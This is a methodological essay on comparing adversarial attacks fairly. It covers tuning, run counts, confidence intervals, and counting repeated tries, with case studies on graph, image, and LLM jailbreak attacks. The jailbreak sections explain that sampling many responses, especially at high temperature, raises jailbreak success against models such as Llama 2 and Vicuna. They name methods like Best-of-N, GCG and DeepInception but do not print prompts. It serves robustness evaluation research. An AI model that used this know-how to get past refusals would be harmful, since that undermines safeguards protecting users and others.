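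Bayesian search complicates comparisons between attacks because each try depends on the ones before it. The previous section's formula for the expected best of n tries assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to a single Bayesian search. A researcher who wants to show how each attack improves with tuning would have to repeat the whole search several times. Random search is therefore the better choice when each try takes little compute. With either method, every attack should get the same kind of search, since using Bayesian search for the new attack and a coarse grid for its rivals would tune them unequally even with the same number of tries.

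### What the search is allowed to see

A gray-box attacker can't see the victim's errors before committing to an attack, but the researcher running the experiment can, so it is easy to give one attack information that no real attacker would have.

For example, suppose an attack has two configurations, and the true success rates are as follows.

| Configuration | Success on the surrogate (%) | Success on the victim (%) |
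|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 30 |
| Y | 42 | 36 |

An attacker who tunes on the surrogate chooses setting X and succeeds on 30% of the victim's targets. A researcher who tunes on the victim's results chooses setting Y and reports 36%. If the researcher tunes the new attack on the victim and an equally good rival on the surrogate, the new attack appears to lead by six points. Tuning on separate targets doesn't solve this, because the researcher still learns which settings work on that victim.

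The attacker can train a second model as a stand-in for the victim, to approximate the victim's behaviour more closely without seeing it. The attacker still uses the surrogate to create the attack, then counts the errors the attack causes in the stand-in. For a poisoning attack, the attacker must retrain the stand-in on the altered data each time. Several stand-ins with different seeds and designs are better than one, because a setting might suit one model's quirks. In a fair comparison, every attack would use the same stand-ins, and the researcher would look at the victim's results only after fixing all the settings.

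Lukas and Kerschbaum used the same idea from the defender's side. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger and so can't measure whether a repair has removed it. They therefore had the defender use only the trusted data to poison a copy of the model with BadNets, an old attack that stamps a patch on images. Because the defender knew this trigger, it could choose the repair settings that reduced the trigger's success rate the most without lowering the model's accuracy by more than two points. They then kept those settings fixed for all six attacks in the study, five of which had not been used to choose them.

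Stand-ins vary in how well they represent the victim. In *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who use a model's predictions to work out whether two nodes were linked in its private training graph. The attackers practised on a stand-in, a model of their own trained on similar data. Wu and colleagues varied the stand-in's design and measured the attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a linked pair above an unlinked one (0.5 for guessing). The best and worst designs differed by an average of only 0.0055 on two sparse citation networks, but by nearly 0.13 on a much denser network of products bought together. This is only indirect evidence about tuning, because the study changed the model that supplied the attack's training data and not the attack's settings, but it suggests that settings chosen on a single stand-in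 could transfer badly on some graphs.

These restrictions depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and can tune on that model directly, so a separate search for each victim is realistic. A gray-box attacker who doesn't know which victim to expect can tune only once for each dataset.

A black-box attacker can tune on the victim too, but doing so uses queries. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) proposed a black-box attack that changes the colour of randomly placed squares in an image and keeps each change that helps. Its only free setting is p, the share of the image that the first squares cover. They point out that even a rough search over p would take far too many queries when the target model is unknown and the aim is to use few. Against ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries per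 image at its best setting. Trying ten values of p on 50 images would therefore take at least 36,500 queries, as many as attacking 500 images at that setting. If a black-box comparison includes tuning on the victim, the tuning queries should be counted in the attack's total.

### Four ideas of a fair comparison

Researchers who agree on all this could still disagree about what a comparison should hold equal. There are at least four reasonable answers, and they suit different claims.

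One option is to run every attack with its **published defaults**, as AttackBench, a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, does. This takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and prevents the tester from searching harder for good settings for a favourite attack. It also measures what people get when they download an attack and run it. But defaults aren't neutral, as the first section explained, and a new attack's defaults are whatever settings its authors have just found to work on the models in their paper.

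In their ImageNet experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the rivals' code with its suggested settings, and ran their own Square Attack with p = 0.05, the best of ten values they had tried on ResNet-50. The attack never failed on that model with any of the ten, so the choice hardly affected the success rate, but it may have affected the number of queries. The closest rival, SignHunter, has no settings to tune and needed 129 queries on average. The Square Attack needed 73 with the best p and up to nearly 140 with others, so a poor choice might have removed its advantage.

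Comparing the best tuned version of each attack suits someone who wants to know how badly a model can fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues came closer to this standard, at least for the competing attacks, in an experiment on an MNIST model trained to resist attack. They ran a grid search over three settings of Bandits (which Chen and colleagues call Bandit) and all the settings of SimBA, another query-based attack, but kept p at its usual value for their own Square Attack. The model's accuracy fell to 16.7% under the Square Attack, compared with 80.1% under Bandits and 87.6% under SimBA. Tuning is unlikely to explain this lead of more than 60 points, since the competing attacks were searched more thoroughly.

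The Square Attack didn't do best in every test. In one ImageNet test, where attacks had to make the model give a specific wrong label, Andriushchenko and colleagues searched SimBA's step size. SimBA then failed on 25.5% of images, while the Square Attack failed on 33.5%.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows when a search has found the best version of an attack. A longer search could always find a better one, especially if the attack has many settings.

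**Equal tuning budgets** stop every search at the same point, so that no attack gets credit for extra tries. If some configurations take much longer to run than others, the budget should be computing time instead of a number of tries. An equal budget can still favor attacks with fewer settings, since 30 tries cover one setting thoroughly but four only thinly. This seems a fair penalty for an attack that is harder to tune, if the ranges searched are sensible. In the white-box Frank-Wolfe comparison, for example, PGD could have been tested with 36 step sizes, including very small ones, in the same number of tries as the new attack.

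**Shared settings that isolate one new component.** The cleanest way to test whether an idea makes an attack stronger is to add that idea and change nothing else. For this reason, benchmarks often use the same settings for all the transfer attacks they compare, which are attacks that build the altered image on one model and try it on another. The link-stealing study is a partial example. Its baselines are older methods that use the nodes' attributes, features of the graph such as the number of neighbours two nodes share, or both. The new attacks add the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues trained all of them with the same loss function, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and listed one grid of settings for all of them. That grid has at least 17,920 combinations, and they don't report how many they tried.

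Shared settings isolate a component's effect only if they suit the version without it. On Cora, adding the predictions to the baseline with both kinds of information raised its AUC from 0.769 to about 0.909, a difference of 14 points. But the baseline that used only graph features scored 0.820. Extra information can't make the best possible classifier worse, because the classifier could ignore it, so the lower score suggests that the combined baseline was badly configured or had overfitted, and the fairer estimate of the gain is about nine points. The same thing happened on both of the product networks in the study.

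An equal-budget comparison can cover most of what the first two standards offer. If the search starts with each attack's default settings, the results after one try compare the attacks as published. If it continues until the scores stop improving, the final results approximate how well each attack performs at its best. Claims that one attack beats another should therefore rest mainly on equal-budget comparisons, and shared settings should be used only to support claims about why it wins.

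### Why copying a published result fails

Copying a competitor's success rate from its original paper takes less time than running and tuning the competitor, but the copied figure reflects that paper's set-up, as the 99% for Nettack in the first section does. It also includes the effects of any bugs in the code.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found such a bug in the code for Bandits. Image classifiers usually expect pixel values on a standard scale. The Bandits code skipped this rescaling when it checked which images the model already classified correctly, so it picked the wrong set of images to attack. After they fixed this, the failure rate on the VGG classifier fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%, and the average number of queries on the Inception v3 classifier fell from 1,117 to 957. When the test limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the failure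 rate on VGG fell from 17.2% to 10.2%.

The bug had made Bandits look worse in its original paper. The Square Attack never failed on VGG in the per-pixel test, so copying the old figure for Bandits would have given the Square Attack a lead of 8.4 points, more than four times its corrected lead. Searching over Bandits' settings would not have revealed the bug, because the settings didn't cause it.

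Even so, Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the results for some other competing attacks from the original papers. Their table has gaps where those papers hadn't tested a model, and nobody knows whether the copied figures contain similar errors.

It is safer to start by reproducing the competitor's published result with its own code, victim and settings. If the figures match, the researcher can move the attack to the new victims and start the search. If they don't, the cause could be a bug in either version, and the researcher should find it before tuning anything. If the original code or victim is no longer available, the researcher may have only the published figure to use. That figure should be kept separate from the new results and labelled with its source and original set-up, and it can't support a claim that one attack beats the other.

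## How many runs are needed, and what does their average show?

Even after a researcher has chosen a configuration for every attack, repeating the whole comparison will give different success rates. Some of this variation comes from the attacks, but much of it comes from the data and models they run on. The number of runs needed depends on how large the variation is, how much of it the attacks share, and how small a gap the researcher wants to detect.

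### What changes from run to run

A graph experiment has at least six sources of variation. The last column shows which ones a fair comparison should hold fixed across attacks within a run.

| Source of variation | What it affects | Same for every attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which papers have known topics, and which can be targets | Yes |
| Victim's starting weights | Which papers the victim labels correctly, and how confidently | Yes |
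| Choice of targets | How hard the attacks' task is | Yes |
| Surrogate's starting weights | Which changes look most damaging | Yes, if the attacks use the same type of surrogate |
| Attack's own random choices | Which changes it makes | No |
| Retraining after poisoning | Which errors count | Same starting weights, different altered data |

Ngo and colleagues choose as targets 50 papers that the victim labels correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten the victim is most sure of, the ten it is least sure of, and ten at random. Training a new victim therefore changes the targets, even on the same split.

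Attacks differ in how random they are. Nettack always makes the change with the best score, so it makes the same changes every time for a given surrogate and target. PGD and PR-BCD calculate a probability for each change, then use those probabilities to draw changes at random.

Poisoning adds another source of variation, because the victim is retrained on the altered graph. A paper that the victim only just labelled correctly before retraining may be mislabelled afterwards, even if the graph is unchanged. Researchers can measure this effect by also retraining on the clean graph and counting the errors. Retraining alone could account for some of the nearly four-point gap between Nettack's evasion and poisoning rates on Cora.

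The claim determines what should change between runs. If it is about one model already in use, runs should keep that victim model fixed and vary only the targets and the attacker's side, such as the surrogate. If it is about GCNs trained on Cora in general, every run needs a new split, victim, surrogate and set of targets.

Many researchers change only the starting weights between runs, which leaves out most of the variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of variation at a time in five ordinary learning tasks, with 200 seeds for each source. The choice of data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search.

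Runs that share a split or a set of hyperparameters also share its quirks, so their results are correlated. If single runs have variance V and each pair has correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

(V ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, the variance of the average approaches ρV instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are no better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly found that averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was, at best, about as precise as averaging two runs with everything redrawn, including the hyperparameter search. Redrawing everything except the search did much better on most tasks, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search.

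### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose n independent runs give success rates x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄. Their standard deviation is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1) )

The standard deviation, s, describes how far single runs typically are from their mean. The standard error, s ÷ √n, describes how much the mean would typically vary if someone repeated the whole set of n runs. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation. A "±" in a table could mean either, so the caption should specify which.

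A 95% confidence interval is

x̄ ± t × s ÷ √n

If many researchers repeated the experiment and each calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. The multiplier t is 2.14 for fifteen runs, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends reporting intervals and uses the common value of 1.96, which is right only for large numbers of runs. With three runs, using 1.96 makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

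### Is PR-BCD's lead on Cora real?

With one edge to flip, PR-BCD succeeded on 241 of 750 targets (32.13%) and Nettack on 222 (29.60%). The main table in Ngo and colleagues' paper gives these rates as percentages but their standard deviations across the fifteen runs as fractions, "± 0.04" and "± 0.05". This is clear from the appendix, where the same standard deviations are 3.50 and 5.19 percentage points. A reader who took the table's figures as percentage points would greatly overestimate PR-BCD's lead relative to the variation between runs.

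If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√( (3.50² + 5.19²) ÷ 15 ) ≈ 1.6 points

The difference is 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.8 to 5.9. PR-BCD may be nearly six points better than Nettack on this test or slightly worse. With spreads this large, a researcher who ran each attack once would see Nettack ahead about a third of the time.

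The result doesn't show that the attacks are equally good either. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) explains that such a claim needs its own test. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if a confidence interval (90% for the usual test) lies entirely within that margin. Here the 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to 5.3, so the test would not support equivalence with a margin of two points, or even five.

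Treating the 750 attempts as independent coin tosses would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.6. That is too large because the targets are a deliberate mix of easy and hard papers, and the mix is the same in each run, so it adds no variation between runs. Suppose the five groups of ten had success rates of 90%, 40%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The average would be 32%, but single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 6.6 if every target had a 32% chance.

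In other experiments, counting only the test cases makes the estimated error much too small, because it ignores differences between trained models. Knopov and Shvai simulated comparisons in which those differences were large. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help. It is safer to calculate one success rate per run and measure how much those rates vary.

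Even then, the fifteen runs are not fully independent, since each split supplied three of them. Under the formula above, a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same split would make the fifteen runs equivalent to 7.5 independent ones and raise the standard error of the difference from 1.6 to 2.3 points. A correlation of 1 would make them equivalent to five and raise it to 2.8 points. A simple precaution is to average the three runs on each split and base the interval on the five averages.

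Fifteen splits with one run each would give more information for the same number of attacks. But Ngo and colleagues repeat their grid search for each split, so ten more splits would add 24,300 training runs for the GCN victim and its surrogate. Reusing the settings from the first five splits would avoid these extra training runs, and the findings of Bouthillier and colleagues suggest it would lose little precision on most tasks.

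### Why attacks should share victims and targets

If a split happens to produce a fragile victim, every attack will do well on it. When all attacks face that same victim, the luck mostly cancels out of the difference between them. This is called pairing. If r is the correlation between two attacks' results across runs, the variance of their difference in a single run is

s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B

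With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of PR-BCD's lead would be 0.8 points instead of 1.6, and the 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 4.3. If the fifteen runs were independent, the interval would exclude zero at any correlation above about 0.5. Readers can't work out the actual correlation, or the interval that depends on it, from the means and standard deviations in the table.

Results for individual targets can be even more informative. If both attacks faced the same 750 targets, PR-BCD's lead of 19 is the number of targets on which only PR-BCD succeeded minus the number on which only Nettack did. That could be 29 minus 10, or 119 minus 100. If the attacks were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these targets, and the standard deviation of the lead would be the square root of the number of such targets. With 39 of them, the standard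 deviation is 6.2, so a lead of 19 would be strong evidence that PR-BCD is better. With 219, it is 14.8, and the lead could easily be luck.

This calculation, known as McNemar's test, treats targets as independent, but targets in the same run share a victim and usually a surrogate. The test can therefore make researchers too confident, and it works best alongside the differences between runs.

Full pairing requires running the attacks on the same victims and targets, as well as the same splits. Ngo and colleagues use the same splits throughout, but they run one attack at a time, training the victim and choosing the targets within each run. The victims and targets therefore match across attacks only if the seeds reproduce them exactly, which can fail because some GPU calculations vary slightly even with a fixed seed. It is more reliable to save each trained victim and its list of targets,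 then run every attack on them.

Results also need pairing by test case when some runs use fewer cases than others. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of language models that train on their own answers, scored one seed on a full set of problems and two others on only 175, so differences between the seeds could have come from the problems. Rescoring the first seed on the same 175 problems required no new model outputs and showed that results still differed between seeds.

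### Choosing the number of runs

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher calculates the standard deviation s of the paired differences and decides on Δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. The number of runs needed is then approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × s² ÷ Δ² + 2

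This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level. The 2 corrects for small samples. With the spreads of PR-BCD and Nettack on Cora, the formula gives the following numbers of independent runs.

| True gap (points) | Uncorrelated results | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 52 | 29 | 15 |
| 1 | 310 | 167 | 82 |

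Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Fifteen well-paired runs might be enough to confirm a lead of 2.5 points, but a one-point lead claimed from five runs has almost no statistical support.

A very small pilot gives a poor estimate of s, which makes the formula's result unreliable. Knopov and Shvai applied a similar calculation to an experiment that had run each of two training methods twice. The methods' results differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the methods were truly identical, the experiment would need about twelve runs of each to have an 80% chance of showing that they were equivalent to within 0.01. Two runs of each gave only about a 3% chance. But the estimate of twelve was itself based on four runs, and the uncertainty in their spread meant that the true requirement could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai advise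 running each method at least five times and planning with a cautiously high estimate of the spread.

Researchers in other fields have also found that results from a few runs can be misleading. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five game-playing algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. When they drew small samples from their 100 runs, the median score across games varied so much that the published order of one pair of algorithms was probably wrong. They concluded that reliable medians would require 50 to 100 runs, far more than is feasible for most projects. In *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of error estimates for models that combine many predictors, several patterns seen with three seeds disappeared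 or reversed with 100.

These numbers don't transfer directly to graph attacks, whose results may vary more or less than game scores. The number of runs needed also depends on how the researcher scores each one. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory in a simulated grid world. When it scored each run only by whether the network had learned the task, detecting a ten-point gap took 93 seeds, and a five-point gap took 369. An attack paper that counts only whether each run broke the model would lose information in the same way.

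Sometimes a comparison needs more test cases rather than more runs. In *Memory or a Clock?*, estimating the gap to within five points took 21 seeds on the maps tested, but 178 if the estimate was to hold for new maps as well. Testing more maps would have been a better use of computing time. Similarly, finding out which attack is better on citation networks in general requires testing more networks, because more runs on Cora only make the comparison on Cora more precise.

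### When the average describes no run at all

On Squirrel, the network of Wikipedia pages, L¹D-RND had a success rate of 24.93 ± 33.09% against a GCN in an evasion attack limited to one edge. A success rate can't be below zero, so a standard deviation larger than the mean indicates a very lopsided distribution. Chance variation among targets can't explain this spread, because if each target had an independent 25% chance of being attacked successfully, runs of 50 targets would have a standard deviation of only about six points.

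The way L¹D-RND uses randomness may explain why results vary between runs. It flips a coin to decide whether to add a link to a well-connected page or remove one of the target's existing links. If it flipped again for each target, every run would include about 25 additions and 25 removals, so the runs would give similar results. But the benchmark's procedure resets the attack after each target. If the reset also restarts the random numbers, the coin lands the same way for all 50 targets in a run, and the attack either adds a link for every target or removes one for every target.

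This is an inference, but it fits the figures well. If five runs succeeded on 70% of targets and ten succeeded on 2.4%, the mean would be 24.93% and the standard deviation 33.0 points. With two edges, the attack's result on Squirrel was 64.53 ± 6.91%, which is consistent with every run having added at least one link by then.

In this reconstruction, a 95% interval for the mean would run from about 7% to 43%, and none of the fifteen runs would fall inside it. The median would be 2.4%, which would not reflect the five runs in which the attack worked very well. The mean would also underestimate what the attack can do, because additions came up in only a third of the runs, whereas a fair coin would produce them half the time, for an average of about 36%. The usual standard error would also be wrong, because the fifteen runs would contain far fewer than fifteen independent coin flips.

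A plot of all fifteen results would have shown this. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a chart of the share of runs that score above each possible level. For the reconstructed results, the line would drop to one third just above 2.4%, then stay flat until 70%. They also recommend averaging only the middle half of the results to reduce the effect of a few extreme ones, but that wouldn't help here because no single number can describe two groups this far apart.

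### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for each attack, run and target, recording the split, the seeds and whether the attack succeeded. Anyone can then pair the results, calculate an interval or look for a pattern like the one on Squirrel. The paper should give the mean for each attack, a confidence interval for each difference it makes a claim about, and the number of independent splits. Separate intervals for two attacks are a poor substitute for an interval on their difference, because they can overlap even when the paired difference is clear.

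It helps to count wins as well as compare averages. Bouthillier and colleagues propose calling method A better than B only if the evidence rules out luck and is compatible with A winning at least 75% of paired runs. In their simulations with 50 runs per method, this criterion missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and wrongly found an improvement about 5% of the time when there was none. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and gave false alarms about 10% of the time.

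If two attacks are equally good, one of them would win at least 12 of fifteen independent runs only 3.5% of the time, but at least 11 about 12% of the time. Five splits are too few for this kind of evidence, because one of two equal attacks would win all five one time in sixteen.

Counting wins across runs also shows when an average hides disagreement between them. With the first seed, one of the training methods in *Phantom Gains* taught the model to solve 20 new problems but made it fail 11 that it had previously solved, a net gain. With the other two seeds, it gained 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24, both net losses. With only three seeds, *Phantom Gains* reports the range of results instead of combining them into a single significance test.

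All of this assumes that the researcher reports every planned run. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of methods for training on private data, describes "seed hacking", in which someone creates a false improvement by selecting a few seeds that favour the new method. Choosing the seeds and the number of runs before seeing any results prevents this. If the first batch is too small, the researcher can use it as a pilot to calculate how many runs the comparison needs, then carry out that number with new seeds.

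## When are repeated tries part of the attack?

Researchers repeat attacks for two reasons. One is to measure how well an attack usually works. For this they should average the runs, because reporting only the luckiest seed would misrepresent the attack's usual performance. The other is to simulate a real attacker who keeps trying. Such an attacker can often try again from a different random start after failing on a target, and needs to succeed only once, so researchers should keep the best try on each target. Further tries on the same target are called restarts.

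Suppose each try by an attack has a 30% chance of success on any target, and a researcher runs the attack five times on the same 50 targets. The same 250 attempts can produce three different success rates.

| How the researcher combines the five runs | Expected success rate (%) | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average the runs | 30 | More precise, but no higher |
| Report the best run | 38 | Rises through luck |
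| Count a target if any try succeeded | 83 | Rises because more targets fall |

The 38% includes selection noise, which would disappear on fresh targets. The 83% would stay about the same on fresh targets if the attack again had five tries at each, and it correctly describes an attacker who gets that many. But a paper that gives its own attack five tries per target and an equally good competitor one will report a 53-point lead that comes entirely from the extra tries.

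### Why worst-case tests keep the best try

Researchers who test a model's robustness usually want to know about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues define this as

average over targets of (maximum over allowed changes of the loss)

where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The maximum is inside the average, so the tester looks for the most damaging change to each target and only then averages over targets. Practical attacks can miss that maximum. PGD climbs from its starting point towards a nearby peak in the loss, and a different start may lead to a higher one. Averaging over the starts would underestimate the damage, because an attacker who has found the highest peak has no use for the others.

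The advice to use restarts dates from a period when many published defences were failing re-tests. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended starting the search from random points near the original image, at least once as a check, and noted that earlier work had found ten or more starting points effective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them. They noted that attacking each image several times from random starts can raise the success rate by 10% or more.

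One of the thirteen defences combines several networks, and its inventors had reported 57% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable calculation and changed the attack's loss function, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts per label, and counted any success along the way. After these 45 attempts per image, accuracy was below 5%. They don't report how much of the last drop came from the restarts alone.

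Image-attack libraries often include the number of restarts as a setting, so two papers can use the same attack with different numbers of tries.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning across attacks and recommend counting a target as broken if any attack in the test breaks it. If one attack breaks 60 of 100 targets and another breaks 50, together they could break anywhere from 60 to 100. This total is useful for judging the model, but not for comparing the attacks.

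### Can the attacker tell which try worked?

Keeping the best try is realistic only if the attacker can recognise it. A white-box attacker can test every attempt on a copy of the victim and use the one that works. A gray-box attacker on a citation network sees only the surrogate, so a fair test would keep the try that does the most damage to the surrogate and count the victim's errors on that try alone. Nettack makes the same changes each time if the surrogate stays the same, so restarts make no difference. To give Nettack a comparable chance, a tester could train a new surrogate for each try.

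Some of the models under attack are themselves random. Tramèr and colleagues tested one such defence, a handwritten-digit classifier that draws random numbers each time it labels an image. It mislabelled even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who keeps submitting the same unaltered image has a better than even chance of an error within 14 tries. This matters if the attacker can submit the image that often and needs only one error. If the attacker has only one try, how reliably each altered image works matters more. The best altered images that Tramèr and colleagues found for this classifier each worked about 90% of the time.

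Most language models also choose each word partly by chance, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. The attacker can read every response and may need only one useful answer, so keeping the best try is often realistic.

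### How quickly tries add up

If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If K tries are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, at least one of 90 tries succeeds about 60% of the time, and at least one of 392 tries succeeds about 98% of the time. The attack is no better at any single try, but someone who saw only the 98% figure would think it nearly perfect.

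The formula applies to one request at a time, and p can vary between requests. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at the first try. If every request has a 10% chance of success, 50 tries at each will break 99.5% of them. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate will stay at 10% however often the attacker tries. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overestimates the success rate whenever p varies.

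Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large K, they show that

success rate after K tries ≈ 1 − c K^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of unbroken requests falls much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally easy. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average p about 9%. Fifty tries would then break about two-thirds of the requests, compared with 99% if each had a 9% chance. Every tenfold increase in tries would remove about 60% of the remaining failures.

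Attacks differ in how p varies, so the leader can change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a method based on random changes to the text trailed a competitor at one try but led at 15. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested eleven attacks, counting each response from the victim as one call. On a small Llama 3.1 model, an attack called TAP led one called Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets would have missed the change in ranking.

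### 392 responses against one

Some papers compare one attack's best-of-many success rate with another's single-try rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a case in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared their method, Generation Exploitation, with an older attack, GCG. On a Llama 2 chat model, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31.

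Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a similar model judged whether it was a success. GCG optimised an addition to each request over 500 steps but then got only one response. By the formula, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would very probably succeed at least once in 392 responses.

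Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but these two numbers aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a similar number of tries by testing 392 of the 500 versions it produces during its search.

They also tested how much the sampling settings matter by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but raised the chance for others from almost zero to a small value. Raising a request's chance of success per try from zero to 1% hardly changes the single-try average, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 49 tries from zero to 39%.

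An elaborate attack can look much better than no attack when it gets more tries. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once. On a small Llama 2 model, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31, and the best method reached 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same unmodified requests 50 times each, the success rate was 0.83.

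The 0.83 and 0.88 come from different judges (the programs that decide whether a response counts as a success), so the small gap between them isn't reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a temperature of 2.0, which an attacker may not be able to set on a hosted model. Even so, most of the best method's apparent benefit could have come from asking 50 times. Most of the other methods scored below 0.6 on this model, so repetition alone may well have beaten them.

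### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. One is that the estimands, the quantities being estimated, are comparable. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response has the same problem. Testing more requests wouldn't help, because it would only measure two different quantities more precisely.

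The other condition is valid measurement, meaning that each rate reflects the quantity it is supposed to estimate. For jailbreaks, this requires requests that are actually harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests include ten about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of these ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The 0.83 for plain repetition comes from the same 160 requests, so it partly measures the model's willingness to answer harmless questions.

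The judge also has to be accurate. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses to each. If it accepts 90% of the first attack's successes and 30% of its failures, the measured rate is 60%. If it accepts 76% and 16% for the second attack, the measured rate is 46%. The judge's errors alone have produced a 14-point lead.

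Giving an attack more tries also gives it more false positives, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, and 98% after 392, even if every response failed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition on a Llama 2 model with 50 unmodified requests. With one response per request, none of their three automated judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with written scoring instructions gave 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, so repetition had exposed real failures of the model.

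### How a 32-point lead became a 50-point deficit

Nguyen and colleagues also compared two jailbreak methods, DeepInception and rewriting, on Vicuna, another small language model. DeepInception puts each request into a fixed template, while rewriting rephrases it over several rounds. In the first test, DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of the 50 requests. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%.

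Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each method at most five responses per request. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. With 50 requests, the choice of requests probably doesn't fully explain either gap. But they ran each test only once, and they don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

It would be easy to attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses, but the second test also changed how rewriting searches.

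| Rewriting's searches | Rounds per search | Most responses | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 64 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Not tested |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | Not tested |

Each round builds on the one before, so a single search may never recover from a bad start, whereas five searches each start differently. Testing the two untested rows would help separate the effect of fewer responses from the effect of fewer starts.

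The best-of-K formula suggests that the number of starts mattered a lot. If one search succeeds 16% of the time, five independent searches would succeed on up to 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58% of requests, which is close to the 64% observed. For DeepInception, five independent tries at 32% would succeed on 85% of requests if all requests were equally easy. The observed rate was 66%, which suggests that the template fails on some requests every time.

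### How to match the tries

The simplest fair rule is to allow every attack the same number of tries at each target and state what counts as a try. He et al. count every response from the victim, including those that arrive in a batch. An attack with nothing left to try stops early. In their tests, CodeAttack had only eight fixed templates but succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, compared with 81.3% for Best-of-N with up to 100 calls.

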